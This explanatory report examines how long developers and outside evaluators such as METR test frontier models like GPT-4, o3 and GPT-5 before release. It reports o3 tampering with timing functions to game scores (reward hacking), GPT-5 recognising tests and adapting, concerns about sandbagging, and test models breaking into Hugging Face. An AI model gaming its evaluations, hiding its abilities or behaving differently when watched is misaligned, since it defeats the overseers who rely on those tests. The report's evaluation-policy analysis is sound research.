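# How long in-house teams and outside evaluators test frontier AI models before release

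## How models are tested before release and how testing time is counted

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test these models before release. They want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it does things nobody asked it to do. The developer's own employees, called the in-house team, do much of the testing. Some developers also allow outside evaluators, which may be nonprofits, companies or government institutes, to test the model separately.

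The evidence is thin that in-house teams have far longer with a model than outsiders do, though many people assume it. For many models that outsiders tested before release, nobody has published how long the tests took, as miclchen points out in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Published durations often measure different things.

### From training to release

A developer trains a model in stages. The model first learns to predict text from a very large body of data, and further training teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse dangerous requests. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and releases the final one.

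*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes in general terms how developers test their own models. It covers practice across member companies, so it doesn't give a timetable for any one of them. During training, staff watch cheap automated indicators, such as how well the model predicts scientific text, for a sudden jump in ability. A model that looks like a small step up from its predecessor may need only automated benchmarks, which take days. For a model near a danger threshold, testers check particular skills that experts think amateurs lack and would need to cause serious harm, such as troubleshooting laboratory work. This takes a few days to a couple of weeks after the testers receive the candidate model, and longer if they find something worrying. In the most demanding tests, novices attempt a simulated attack sequence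 with and without the model's help. The Forum acknowledges that these tests cost too much to repeat for every model.

A couple of weeks is much less than the months people tend to imagine, but it covers only one kind of assessment and excludes the monitoring during training.

Outside evaluators may join before the model is finished. OpenAI told the survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors of o3, a model it released in April 2025, received early checkpoints and then the final launch candidates. Four evaluators come up again and again:

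- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures how much a model can do on its own, AI research included.
- Apollo Research specialises in detecting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not give it.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a British government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities, including in hacking and chemistry.
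- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) is its American counterpart, which went by the name US AI Safety Institute until 2025, as Frazier, Knight and Patja (2025), in *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models*, record.

The developer tests the model, fixes what it can and tests again before deciding whether to release it, as Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The Forum's report describes how designated people, often separate from the testers, decide whether to release the model and formally accept any remaining risk. At release, the developer usually publishes a system card, its report on the model's tests and safeguards.

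Many developers use a new model for real work among their own staff and systems before releasing it, a practice known as internal deployment. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) contrasts AI with cars and toys, where the main risk falls on the customer and a test before sale makes sense. Testing can also go wrong. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for safety broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, that must be complete before the model can be used internally. Such in-house testing can begin well before any outsider has access.

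### Three ways to count

The testing window is the calendar time from a tester's first usable access to a model until testing ends or the model is released, whichever comes first. This is the easiest measure of testing time to find, but also the most likely to be misread.

The first difficulty in counting testing time is that the testing window may start with an early checkpoint or with the final one, and the two can differ considerably. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model may change so much in the last weeks before release that the tested version no longer resembles the released one. Some developers are trying to address this by testing a checkpoint close to the final one and then using automated measurements to confirm that later changes were small, but the Forum says these techniques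 are not yet reliable. An evaluator given three weeks may therefore spend most of that time on a version that is never released.

Evaluators may have less usable testing time than the length of their access suggests. Axios reports that outside researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and have to wait when they reach the developer's cap on requests. miclchen cautions that access seven days before launch does not mean seven days of testing, since an evaluator may have to finish and report well before launch day. Counting weekends also makes a large difference over periods this short. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with GPT-6 Astra and narrowed the scope of its assessment. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, SecureBio said it ended up with "4 business days (6 calendar days)".

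Calendar time also leaves out how many people were working. A person-week, which is one person working full time for one week, measures effort rather than duration. Charnock and colleagues assume constant staffing, so in their analysis a longer testing window means more expert hours. That assumption is reasonable for comparing a short outside test with a long one, but not for comparing a handful of outsiders with a large department inside the company.

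Testing time can therefore be counted in three separate ways: calendar time with any checkpoint, calendar time with the final checkpoint, and person-weeks. The following example uses invented numbers to show how far these counts can diverge.

Suppose an outside team of four has three weeks with a model before launch, and an in-house team of twenty has about eight. The developer finishes the final checkpoint two weeks (ten working days) before launch and gives it to both teams immediately. Everyone works full time on this model alone until launch day.

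| Invented example | Outside team (4 people) | In-house team (20 people) | In-house advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar weeks, any checkpoint | 3 | 8 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Person-weeks, any checkpoint | 12 | 160 | 13.3 to 1 |
| Calendar weeks, final checkpoint only | 2 | 2 | none |
| Person-weeks, final checkpoint only | 8 | 40 | 5 to 1 |

In this example, accurate statements can give a misleading picture. The developer could correctly say that its staff put in thirteen times as much work as the outsiders, and a critic could correctly reply that both teams had the same amount of time with the model that people will use. If the outsiders lose half their working time to a shared, capped connection, their 8 person-weeks with the final checkpoint fall to 4 and the developer's advantage doubles to 10 to 1, although both teams can still report two weeks of access.

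The in-house team's six earlier weeks should surely count at least in part, because a test built and repaired on an early checkpoint will usually still run on the final one. The scores carry over only if the model has barely changed. Outside evaluators can also benefit a little from early preparation, since those with their own tasks can prepare them on older, public models before their testing window opens.

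### What testers do with the time

Testers start by running their existing tests on the new model. This part is quick when the tests work, but often a tool inside the test environment fails, or the model formats its answer in a way that the scoring program cannot read. A low score may then reflect a bug, which someone has to find. The Forum asks testers to separate easily fixed problems like these from real limits on what the model can do.

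The next step is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. Testers try different prompts, give the model tools, build software scaffolds around it (programs that let it plan, act and check its results over many steps) or train it further on the task. They also want versions of the model that rarely refuse, because a refusal can hide an ability that a determined attacker would get at anyway. This work has no natural end, because testers might always find a better scaffold with more time. When they find no dangerous ability, the strength of that evidence depends on how much effort they put into looking.

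Testers must also repeat runs, because the same model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, and a handful of attempts gives a poor estimate of how often it succeeds. Deeper access to the model can reduce the time this takes. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words gets a steadier estimate from fewer attempts. But more time can't always make up for limited access, since some hidden flaws are very hard to find from the model's outputs alone.

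Building new tests takes longer, and testers keep having to do it for strong models. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the test material in training (contamination), so its staff built an internal version from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently. During that test, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. An outside evaluator attempting something similar may be limited more by money than by time. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a single unpublished flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

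Finally, evaluators have to read what the model wrote. The most revealing part is often the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company let several outside organisations read GPT-5's chain of thought when they tested the model in 2025, so that they could catch it deliberately underperforming. Reading matters more as evaluation awareness grows, meaning that models recognise they are being tested and perhaps behave differently as a result. A test that finds no problems is weak reassurance if the model recognised it as a test. Running the same test more times will not fix that, but time to read transcripts and design less obvious tests might help.

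Evaluators with little time tend to spend it on the early steps in this sequence. Charnock and colleagues judge that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, and usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build scaffolds or repeat failed runs. For comparison, the EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues' judgement is plausible given the work just described, but it rests on published evaluation reports and talks with experts rather than on an experiment that gave similar teams different amounts of time and compared their findings. How quickly the benefit of extra weeks declines is still a matter of opinion.

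### The argument from time

Developers have more time with their models than outsiders do. If more time makes for better tests, that is a reason to rely more on developers' own assessments than on those of outsiders.

Developers have made similar claims. In a companion report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum credits internal teams with "deep knowledge of their systems and development processes" and says outside tests can complement internal processes but not replace them. To learn how dangerous its openly downloadable gpt-oss models could become if misused, OpenAI itself trained them for misuse and asked outsiders to review the methods, reasoning that few organisations beyond the major AI companies could run such an experiment. These claims about knowledge and equipment may well be true, but they do not establish how many weeks any team had for testing.

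The opposing view is that the developer decides how long outsiders have to test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says testers get little time and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. On this view, a company that gives outsiders late access cannot cite their haste as a reason to prefer its own results.

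That complaint is fair, but it addresses only part of the argument. A rushed test is weaker evidence no matter who rushed it, and anyone relying on it today has to discount it. The complaint does change the remedy. If the developer controls the testing window, it can lengthen it or bring in outsiders for an embedded assessment, with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. Extra in-house time also doesn't address the other worry that Brundage and colleagues raise, about companies "checking their own homework", because an employee given two months to test a model still works for the company that wants to launch it.

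Developers have good-faith reasons for short testing windows. Charnock and colleagues note that longer outside tests tie up company staff, can delay a launch, and may produce results for a model that has since changed. The last problem also affects in-house teams. A developer that finishes its final checkpoint ten days before launch cannot give anyone, including its own staff, three weeks to test it unless it postpones the launch.

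## OpenAI's own testing time from GPT-4 to o3

The best-known evidence about in-house testing time concerns OpenAI. The company's testing time shrank between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and the release of o3 in April 2025, and OpenAI has confirmed part of this. The usual account is that OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 and that its testers had only days with o3. Those figures overstate the fall, because the six months included a great deal besides testing.

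### GPT-4: six months of mixed work

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, and the company began recruiting outside experts that month. It released the model about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. OpenAI said it spent the often-cited "six months on safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before launch. Some safety work, such as tests of earlier checkpoints, started sooner.

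"Finished training" must refer to the first, text-prediction stage, because OpenAI kept training GPT-4 for months afterwards. Staff and outside experts looked for harmful behaviour, and staff then retrained the model to reduce it and tested again. Staff also built automated tests for hate speech, self-harm advice and illegal advice to run on each new checkpoint. To teach the model when to refuse, they had a copy of GPT-4 grade its answers against a written rubric, and the model was rewarded for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. By launch, GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said it had spent the six months "iteratively aligning" the model, meaning bringing its behaviour closer to what the company wanted. OpenAI's staff were by then using GPT-4 in customer support, sales and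 programming.

OpenAI said it waited six months partly because it feared that a fast release would push rivals to hurry and let their safety standards slip. The length of the delay is therefore a poor guide to how much time the tests needed.

OpenAI gives only one date for its in-house testing of the version of GPT-4 it launched. On 10 March 2023, four days before release, staff carried out adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. They had already tested several similar versions, and may have had the launch version for some time before that date. But if it was new that week, the in-house team also had only days to test it.

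More than 50 outside experts in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear risk helped test GPT-4. They worked with early versions and with later ones whose safeguards were unfinished. Testers compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on questions about unconventional weapons and found that it sometimes shortened the research by several hours. Another tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemical literature, modifying molecules and checking whether a supplier sold them. The tester started with a leukaemia drug, as a harmless stand-in for something dangerous, and found alternatives that anyone could try to buy.

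The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and gather money and other resources. ARC built a simple scaffold that let the model run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. The versions it tested were ineffective at the task. But ARC did not have the final version and could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular purpose). OpenAI acknowledged that the final version could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better, both of which mattered for this task. It said ARC would have to fine-tune and test that version before anyone could reach a reliable judgement.

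OpenAI did not state how many weeks ARC had for testing. It did disclose limits on which versions ARC could test and what ARC could do with them. More weeks with the same early versions would not have removed those limits.

### GPT-4o: one week, by OpenAI's own account

In May 2024, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that works with speech and images as well as text. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing models for catastrophic risks and deciding whether to release them. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place.

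That summer the Washington Post reported, in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted, that testers had compressed these evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. The Post relied on three people who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process." They described pressure to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, and said the company had sent invitations to a launch party before the tests began.

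A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously but on the company's behalf, confirmed that the team had one week for the tests and said this was enough to complete them. He conceded that the schedule had been "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its approach. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She also said the company had committed to allowing more time in future.

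The team had prepared for the short testing period. A few weeks before launch, it began dry runs so that the tests could start as soon as the model arrived. It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the advisers who would review the results that they would have little time. In April, it agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier iteration of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

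All this makes the single week look less reckless. Dry runs can catch broken tools and booking problems before testing starts, and a tested fallback gives leaders an alternative to releasing a model that worries them. But the team could not study unexpected behaviour in the new version in advance, and a week leaves little time to follow up a strange result. The employees who complained had expected the model to pass anyway, but they objected that OpenAI treated the new process as an afterthought.

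The problem was reportedly older than GPT-4o. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, said in a podcast interview that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. Outsiders could not easily check any of these claims at the time because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4o's system card until 8 August, about three months after launch.

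### The Financial Times report on o3

The claim that testing time had fallen from months to days comes from the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). It was published on 11 April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to assess its models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week.

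The people interviewed compared this with the six months of testing for GPT-4. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* repeats one interviewee's statement that testers had found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 two months into the work. If that is right, a one-week test might have missed them. It is less clear why finding them took two months. GPT-4's testers were inventing many of their methods as they went, and a later team that already had those methods might have found the same capabilities sooner.

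The sources blamed competition from companies such as Meta, Google and xAI. In Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, a person who was testing o3 said, "Because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster," and called the approach reckless.

OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning customised versions of its models to test how far someone could push them towards misuse, such as making a virus more transmissible. This testing takes specialised data and outside experts. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the Financial Times also found OpenAI had done it only for older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, gave a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o but none for anything newer. Steven Adler told the newspaper that if OpenAI was not keeping this commitment,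 "the public deserves to know". Adler once led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, according to the notes to a Lawfare podcast by Frazier and Adler.

A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it "bad practice" for the company to test checkpoints and then release something different. Months earlier, the blogger Zvi had made a similar complaint in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, arguing that OpenAI's published results for o1, an earlier reasoning model, did not describe the version it released.

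OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and, according to Windows Central, had let it set aside less time for testing. It said the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models. It also pointed out that there is no agreed standard for work such as fine-tuning, and said it followed best practice and documented what it did. According to The Decoder, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, thought the company had the balance between speed and thoroughness about right.

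Automation is a reasonable answer for tests that already exist. GPT-4's team had to design many of its tests from scratch, whereas o3's team could easily rerun a large set on each checkpoint. Automation is a weaker answer to Adler, because building a customised model and finding out what it can do still takes skilled people and time. Running tests faster also doesn't give anyone more time to read the transcripts.

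The claim about near-identical checkpoints is harder to judge. If it is true, testing a checkpoint early is good practice because it gives testers more time with something very close to the finished product. But late changes can matter a lot. OpenAI had said that the final version of GPT-4 improved on some of the weaknesses that held back the versions ARC tested. If a company wants people to trust results from a checkpoint, it needs to show what changed afterwards or release the version it tested, as OpenAI was prepared to do with GPT-4o.

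### Whether the figures measure the same thing

The comparison between GPT-4 and o3 mixes time with any checkpoint and time with the final one. The table separates the two as far as the evidence allows.

| Model and release | Earlier versions and preparation | At or near the final version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About six months, including retraining and other safety work | In-house adversarial testing four days before release |
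| GPT-4o, May 2024 | A few weeks of dry runs, plus tests of an earlier iteration | One week of in-house evaluations |
| o3, April 2025 | 15 days for METR; no figure for staff | Days for staff and outsiders, though on which version is unclear |

The METR figure, which comes from OpenAI's system card for o3, suggests that at least one outside evaluator had rather longer than "days", although it was testing earlier checkpoints. METR's own statement gives more detail on the limits of that work.

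The claim that testing fell from six months to days compares GPT-4's entry in the middle column with o3's in the right-hand column. The right-hand column alone shows no clear fall. The timing of the supposed cut is also misleading. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) described a change from months to days, but OpenAI's main evaluations had already shrunk to a week by May 2024, almost a year before the Financial Times article.

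Testers probably had less time with a nearly full-strength model for o3 than for GPT-4, though nobody has published the figures needed to say how much less. GPT-4's early versions were a good guide to much of what the final model could do, because its abilities came mostly from the first stage of training. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement that the later training did not improve exam performance. Testers who received the model in the autumn of 2022 therefore had months to explore something close to its full strength on many tasks. OpenAI trained o3 to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training reinforces the approaches that work. A checkpoint from early in that process may be much weaker than the finished model, so the useful part of the testing window probably begins later.

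Readers cannot tell how many of the eight people worked for OpenAI or which model each had in mind. Testers have an interest in asking for more time, and OpenAI has an interest in saying it gave them enough. The GPT-4o figure deserves the most confidence because both sides gave it. The o3 figure is plausible because it fits the earlier pattern and OpenAI responded to it by defending its own efficiency, but it is too vague to use as a measurement.

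The Financial Times reports that in-house teams and outsiders both had only days to test o3, which is the report's most important detail for comparing the two groups. When a company's leaders set a launch date, they can cut testing time for employees as well as outsiders. o3 therefore cannot be used to argue that in-house results deserve more trust because staff had months with the model, and GPT-4o is a poor example too.

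The two sides may still have had different amounts of time, since "days" could mean three for an outsider and nine for an employee. Staff can also prepare in ways that most outsiders can't, as the GPT-4o team did when it tested an earlier iteration and rehearsed for weeks. The evidence from these three launches fits a modest in-house advantage that builds up before the final version exists and mostly disappears once it does. It doesn't support an advantage of months when the company decides whether to release.

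### What OpenAI has stated since

Four days after the Financial Times article, OpenAI issued a second version of its rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and o3 was the first model it launched under them. OpenAI's advisers reviewed the test results and concluded that o3 did not reach the "High" threshold for biological and chemical, cyber or self-improvement risks. OpenAI did not say with that conclusion how long it had tested o3 in-house.

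In November 2025 OpenAI described how it works with outside assessors, covering their access, pay, confidentiality and right to publish. It set no minimum testing time for them. The only duration it mentioned was "multi-week", for the outside review of its gpt-oss methods. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed the launch of GPT-6 Astra for safety reasons while it worked to strengthen its security, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

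## METR's tests of OpenAI models from o1-preview to GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI has published few dates for its own testing. METR's tests of the company's models are better documented, and they show what an outside evaluator could conclude with different amounts of time and information. METR accepts no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but developers give it access to their models and credit to run them.

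The table covers seven tests between September 2024 and June 2026.

| Model and release | METR's testing window | Version METR tested | What OpenAI shared besides ordinary access |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 6 days, or 14 counting an early version | Early version, then o1-preview | Nothing that OpenAI mentions |
| o1, December 2024 | OpenAI gives none | Earlier checkpoint | No details of tool formats |
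| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | Some in-house results |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Earlier checkpoints | Some in-house results |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Three weeks of testing, four weeks from first access to release | Checkpoints from 10 July onwards | Some chains of thought, written assurances |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Two weeks | Early checkpoint, then the final one | Some chains of thought, written assurances |
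| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR gives none | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | Raw chain of thought, setup guide, answers to a risk questionnaire |

METR's time with the models rose from under a week to about three weeks and then fell to two. The amount of information OpenAI gave METR grew more steadily. The effects of time and information are hard to separate, but in several of these cases the information seems to have mattered more than extra days would have.

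### o1-preview and o1: failures that looked fixable

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, METR received an early version on 26 August, the smaller o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September. METR stopped testing on 9 September, after six days with o1-preview, including a weekend. It dates its report to the day of release, so it had three more days to finish writing.

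METR set the models multi-step tasks in virtual computer environments. In a basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best public model on these tasks. o1-preview struggled to use its tools and respond to feedback from the environment, but it seemed better than public models at writing code in one step and making sensible plans. METR then adapted the scaffold, for instance by having the model choose among several options at each step or advise other models. With these changes, the agents did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in the basic scaffold. Changes aimed at o1-preview had smaller and mixed effects on other models, which suggests that they fixed a poor fit between o1-preview and METR's scaffold.

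METR could not set a confident upper bound on what o1-preview could do, because that requires evidence that further elicitation would add little. Instead, a small amount of work on the scaffold had raised scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable. Only a small proportion seemed to reflect fundamental limits of the model. METR thought that more computation at the time of answering, or a little fine-tuning, would raise the scores again. More time would very probably have helped, because METR was still finding improvements when its testing ended.

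METR gave the adapted agent seven tasks based on difficult parts of frontier AI research, and the agent made some real progress on two. It did somewhat worse than the best public model, but OpenAI says the slow connection made the comparison imprecise.

Other outside testers had longer than METR's six days. OpenAI gave its red teamers, experts who look for harmful behaviour, various versions of the o1 models from early August to mid-September.

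OpenAI's in-house results for o1-preview had a different weakness, because they came mostly from a near-final version. With 12 attempts at each challenge, that version solved 26.7% of high-school-level hacking challenges, while the final version solved 43.0%. On professional challenges, the share rose from 2.5% to 7.3%. OpenAI still rated the risk as low after seeing the higher scores.

OpenAI released the full o1 model in December 2024. According to the December edition of OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), METR tested an earlier checkpoint and again had to adapt its scaffold. In the basic scaffold, o1 did worse than a public model. When it could choose among six options at each step, it did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in the basic scaffold and about as well as people given two hours per task. It also worked out the hidden rules of a complex environment by experiment, a task at which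 METR had never seen a public model succeed.

Even after these adaptations, METR estimated that about 70% of the failures were probably spurious, including cases where the model failed to use its tools correctly. METR did not know which tool-use formats OpenAI had trained the model on, and lacked other training details that would have helped it understand the model's abilities. It therefore did not treat its result as a good upper bound on those abilities.

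The missing tool formats are the clearest example in this series of how time and information can substitute for each other. An outside evaluator can spend days working out by trial and error what format a model uses to call tools, while an in-house team can ask a colleague. Longer access would have let METR remove more of the spurious failures, but with a short technical note from OpenAI, it might have removed many of them on the first day. METR published its findings on o1 on 31 January 2025, about eight weeks after the date of OpenAI's card.

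### GPT-4.5 and o3: more days and the same caveat

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released on 27 February 2025, was the company's largest language model but not its strongest at reasoning. In the model's system card, OpenAI (2025) reported that METR had access to an earlier checkpoint for seven days. OpenAI also shared some of its in-house results and helped METR interpret them.

METR ran what the card calls quick experiments, using a scaffold it had optimised for o1. The scores fell between those of GPT-4o and o1. This agreed with the in-house results, which made METR's findings more robust. METR thought outside evaluators could do more of this kind of work, verifying a developer's results instead of producing everything themselves. That would suit a short testing window, but it works only if the developer shares results that outsiders can check.

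The GPT-4.5 test also introduced the measure that METR used for later models, the time horizon. METR collects tasks and estimates how long each takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to do them. It then has the model attempt the tasks and fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. One way to write such a curve is

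p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks. When t equals h, the chance is one half. GPT-4.5 had a time horizon of about 30 minutes. If k were 1, such a model would succeed on about 20% of two-hour tasks. The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks a model can handle and does not mean that the model works for 30 minutes.

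METR next tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports that this work took 15 days, while METR, as quoted by miclchen, put it at "only three weeks". OpenAI probably counted working days, since three weeks contain 15 of them, but neither figure comes with start and end dates to confirm this.

METR estimated a time horizon of about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. Both models did better than METR had projected from past trends. o3 also cheated in roughly 1% of all attempts, exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. On a task to speed up an operation on a graphics chip, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts. In some cases it replaced the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short run. METR scored successful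 cheating as zero.

TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying it tested o3 in a "relatively short time". METR had used only simple agent scaffolds and expected that more elicitation effort could produce higher scores. It had made much the same complaint about o1-preview, although it had at least twice as long to test o3. The time an evaluator needs depends on how much work it takes to elicit a particular model's best performance, so more days do not by themselves make a test more adequate.

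o3's cheating also made METR concerned about possible sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is. METR saw nothing in o3's outputs that suggested deliberate sandbagging, but sandbagging might not be visible there, so a longer testing window would not have removed the concern. OpenAI's summary of METR's report concludes that reliable detection will probably require evaluators to analyse the model's internal reasoning.

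OpenAI's system cards for GPT-4.5 and o3 include an identically worded caveat that testing the capabilities of a fully trained model allows outsiders to give only "limited safety assurances". The suggested remedies are testing during development, testing for sandbagging and accounting for known gaps in elicitation.

OpenAI's staff could start testing earlier than METR and had more methods to choose from. They ran automated tests of GPT-4.5 throughout training and on early checkpoints, then ran an automated set on the launched model. They followed a similar pattern with o3, and for their biology tests they also used a "helpful-only" version trained to respond even to unsafe requests. OpenAI doesn't say how many days any of this took, but the final set of tests was automated and may have been quick.

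### GPT-5: the assurances

METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, according to miclchen. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, exactly four weeks after METR first got access. Both organizations describe the evaluation as three weeks of work, but it is unclear whether METR's access continued until launch day.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI let METR read the model's chain of thought in some of the tests. It also provided all the key background information that METR asked for. METR had drawn up a list of assumptions that had to hold for its results to mean what they seemed to mean, and OpenAI responded with written assurances such as these:

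- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and had put no direct pressure on GPT-5 in training to hide its reasoning.
- The abilities METR measured were consistent with the increase in training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think that GPT-5's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume.
- OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and of no elicitation technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance.

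METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, mislead researchers significantly about its abilities, sabotage AI development, or keep itself running independently of people (which METR calls rogue replication). It expected these conclusions to hold with some margin, even if models improved again by as much as they had from o3 to GPT-5.

METR's conclusions about research and replication relied heavily on ordinary testing. It estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes (95% confidence interval 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes), which fitted the long-term trend. It also examined the failures and found at least seven tasks where GPT-5 never succeeded and METR was confident that the failures were real. With o1, it had judged most failures spurious. Sorting failures this way takes staff time, so a longer window probably helps. The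 assurance about elicitation also mattered, because METR could not have searched in three weeks for every technique that OpenAI's researchers might have discovered.

To judge whether GPT-5 was misleading researchers, METR needed access to the model's reasoning, which extra days of testing could not replace. METR used a monitor based on o4-mini to review 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. People who read some of the reasoning themselves found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned that it was being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. In one run it correctly identified the exact METR task, although in others it guessed the wrong test or the wrong organisation.

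A chain of thought is less reassuring if training has taught the model to keep incriminating reasoning out of it. As an outside evaluator, METR could not see the training, so its conclusion depended partly on OpenAI's word that it had not trained the model this way. METR acknowledged that it had not taken rigorous countermeasures and that a sufficiently capable model could deliberately undermine its tests. It thought GPT-5 was probably not capable enough, because consistently faking the results without detection would have required an unlikely jump in ability. METR drew on the background information as well as its own measurements to reach this judgement.

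The expected safety margin was based on METR's measurements, which placed GPT-5 on the existing trend, and on OpenAI's statement to METR that the scale of training gave no reason to expect a break from that trend.

A comparison with o3 offers reasonable evidence that added information, rather than added time, mainly explains why METR could conclude more about GPT-5. By METR's count, it spent three weeks on each model. With o3, it warned that the test was short and that it could offer only limited assurance. With GPT-5, it reached conclusions about specific dangers and said OpenAI's background information gave it "much higher confidence" than in its previous evaluations before release. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) likewise credits the checklist of assurances and the automated review of GPT-5's reasoning, and does not mention extra time. The comparison isn't controlled, however. METR had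 gained experience by the time it tested GPT-5, and if OpenAI's figure of 15 days for o3 refers to calendar days, METR had about a week longer with GPT-5.

METR identified another limit, the timing of its tests. Serious risks of these kinds can arise during internal deployment, or if someone steals the model before release, so if METR had found any, the best time to act would already have passed when it received access. Delaying the launch to double METR's testing window would not have fixed this. METR would have needed access earlier in development, or the previous model's assessment would have needed enough safety margin to cover the next model.

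### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: two weeks with a changing model

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model built for programming, METR published a dated log of its access. It shows how little of a two-week window an evaluator may be able to use for its final results. In its report, METR gives these dates in November 2025:

- On 4 November, METR received an early checkpoint. The next day it gained access to that checkpoint's reasoning and sent OpenAI its list of assurance questions.
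- On 7 November, it received another checkpoint.
- On 10 November, OpenAI answered the most critical questions.
- On 11 November, METR learned that the checkpoint from 7 November was the final one.
- On 12 November, it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint's results and that it should ideally run the tests again.
- On 14 November, METR sent OpenAI a preliminary version of its report.

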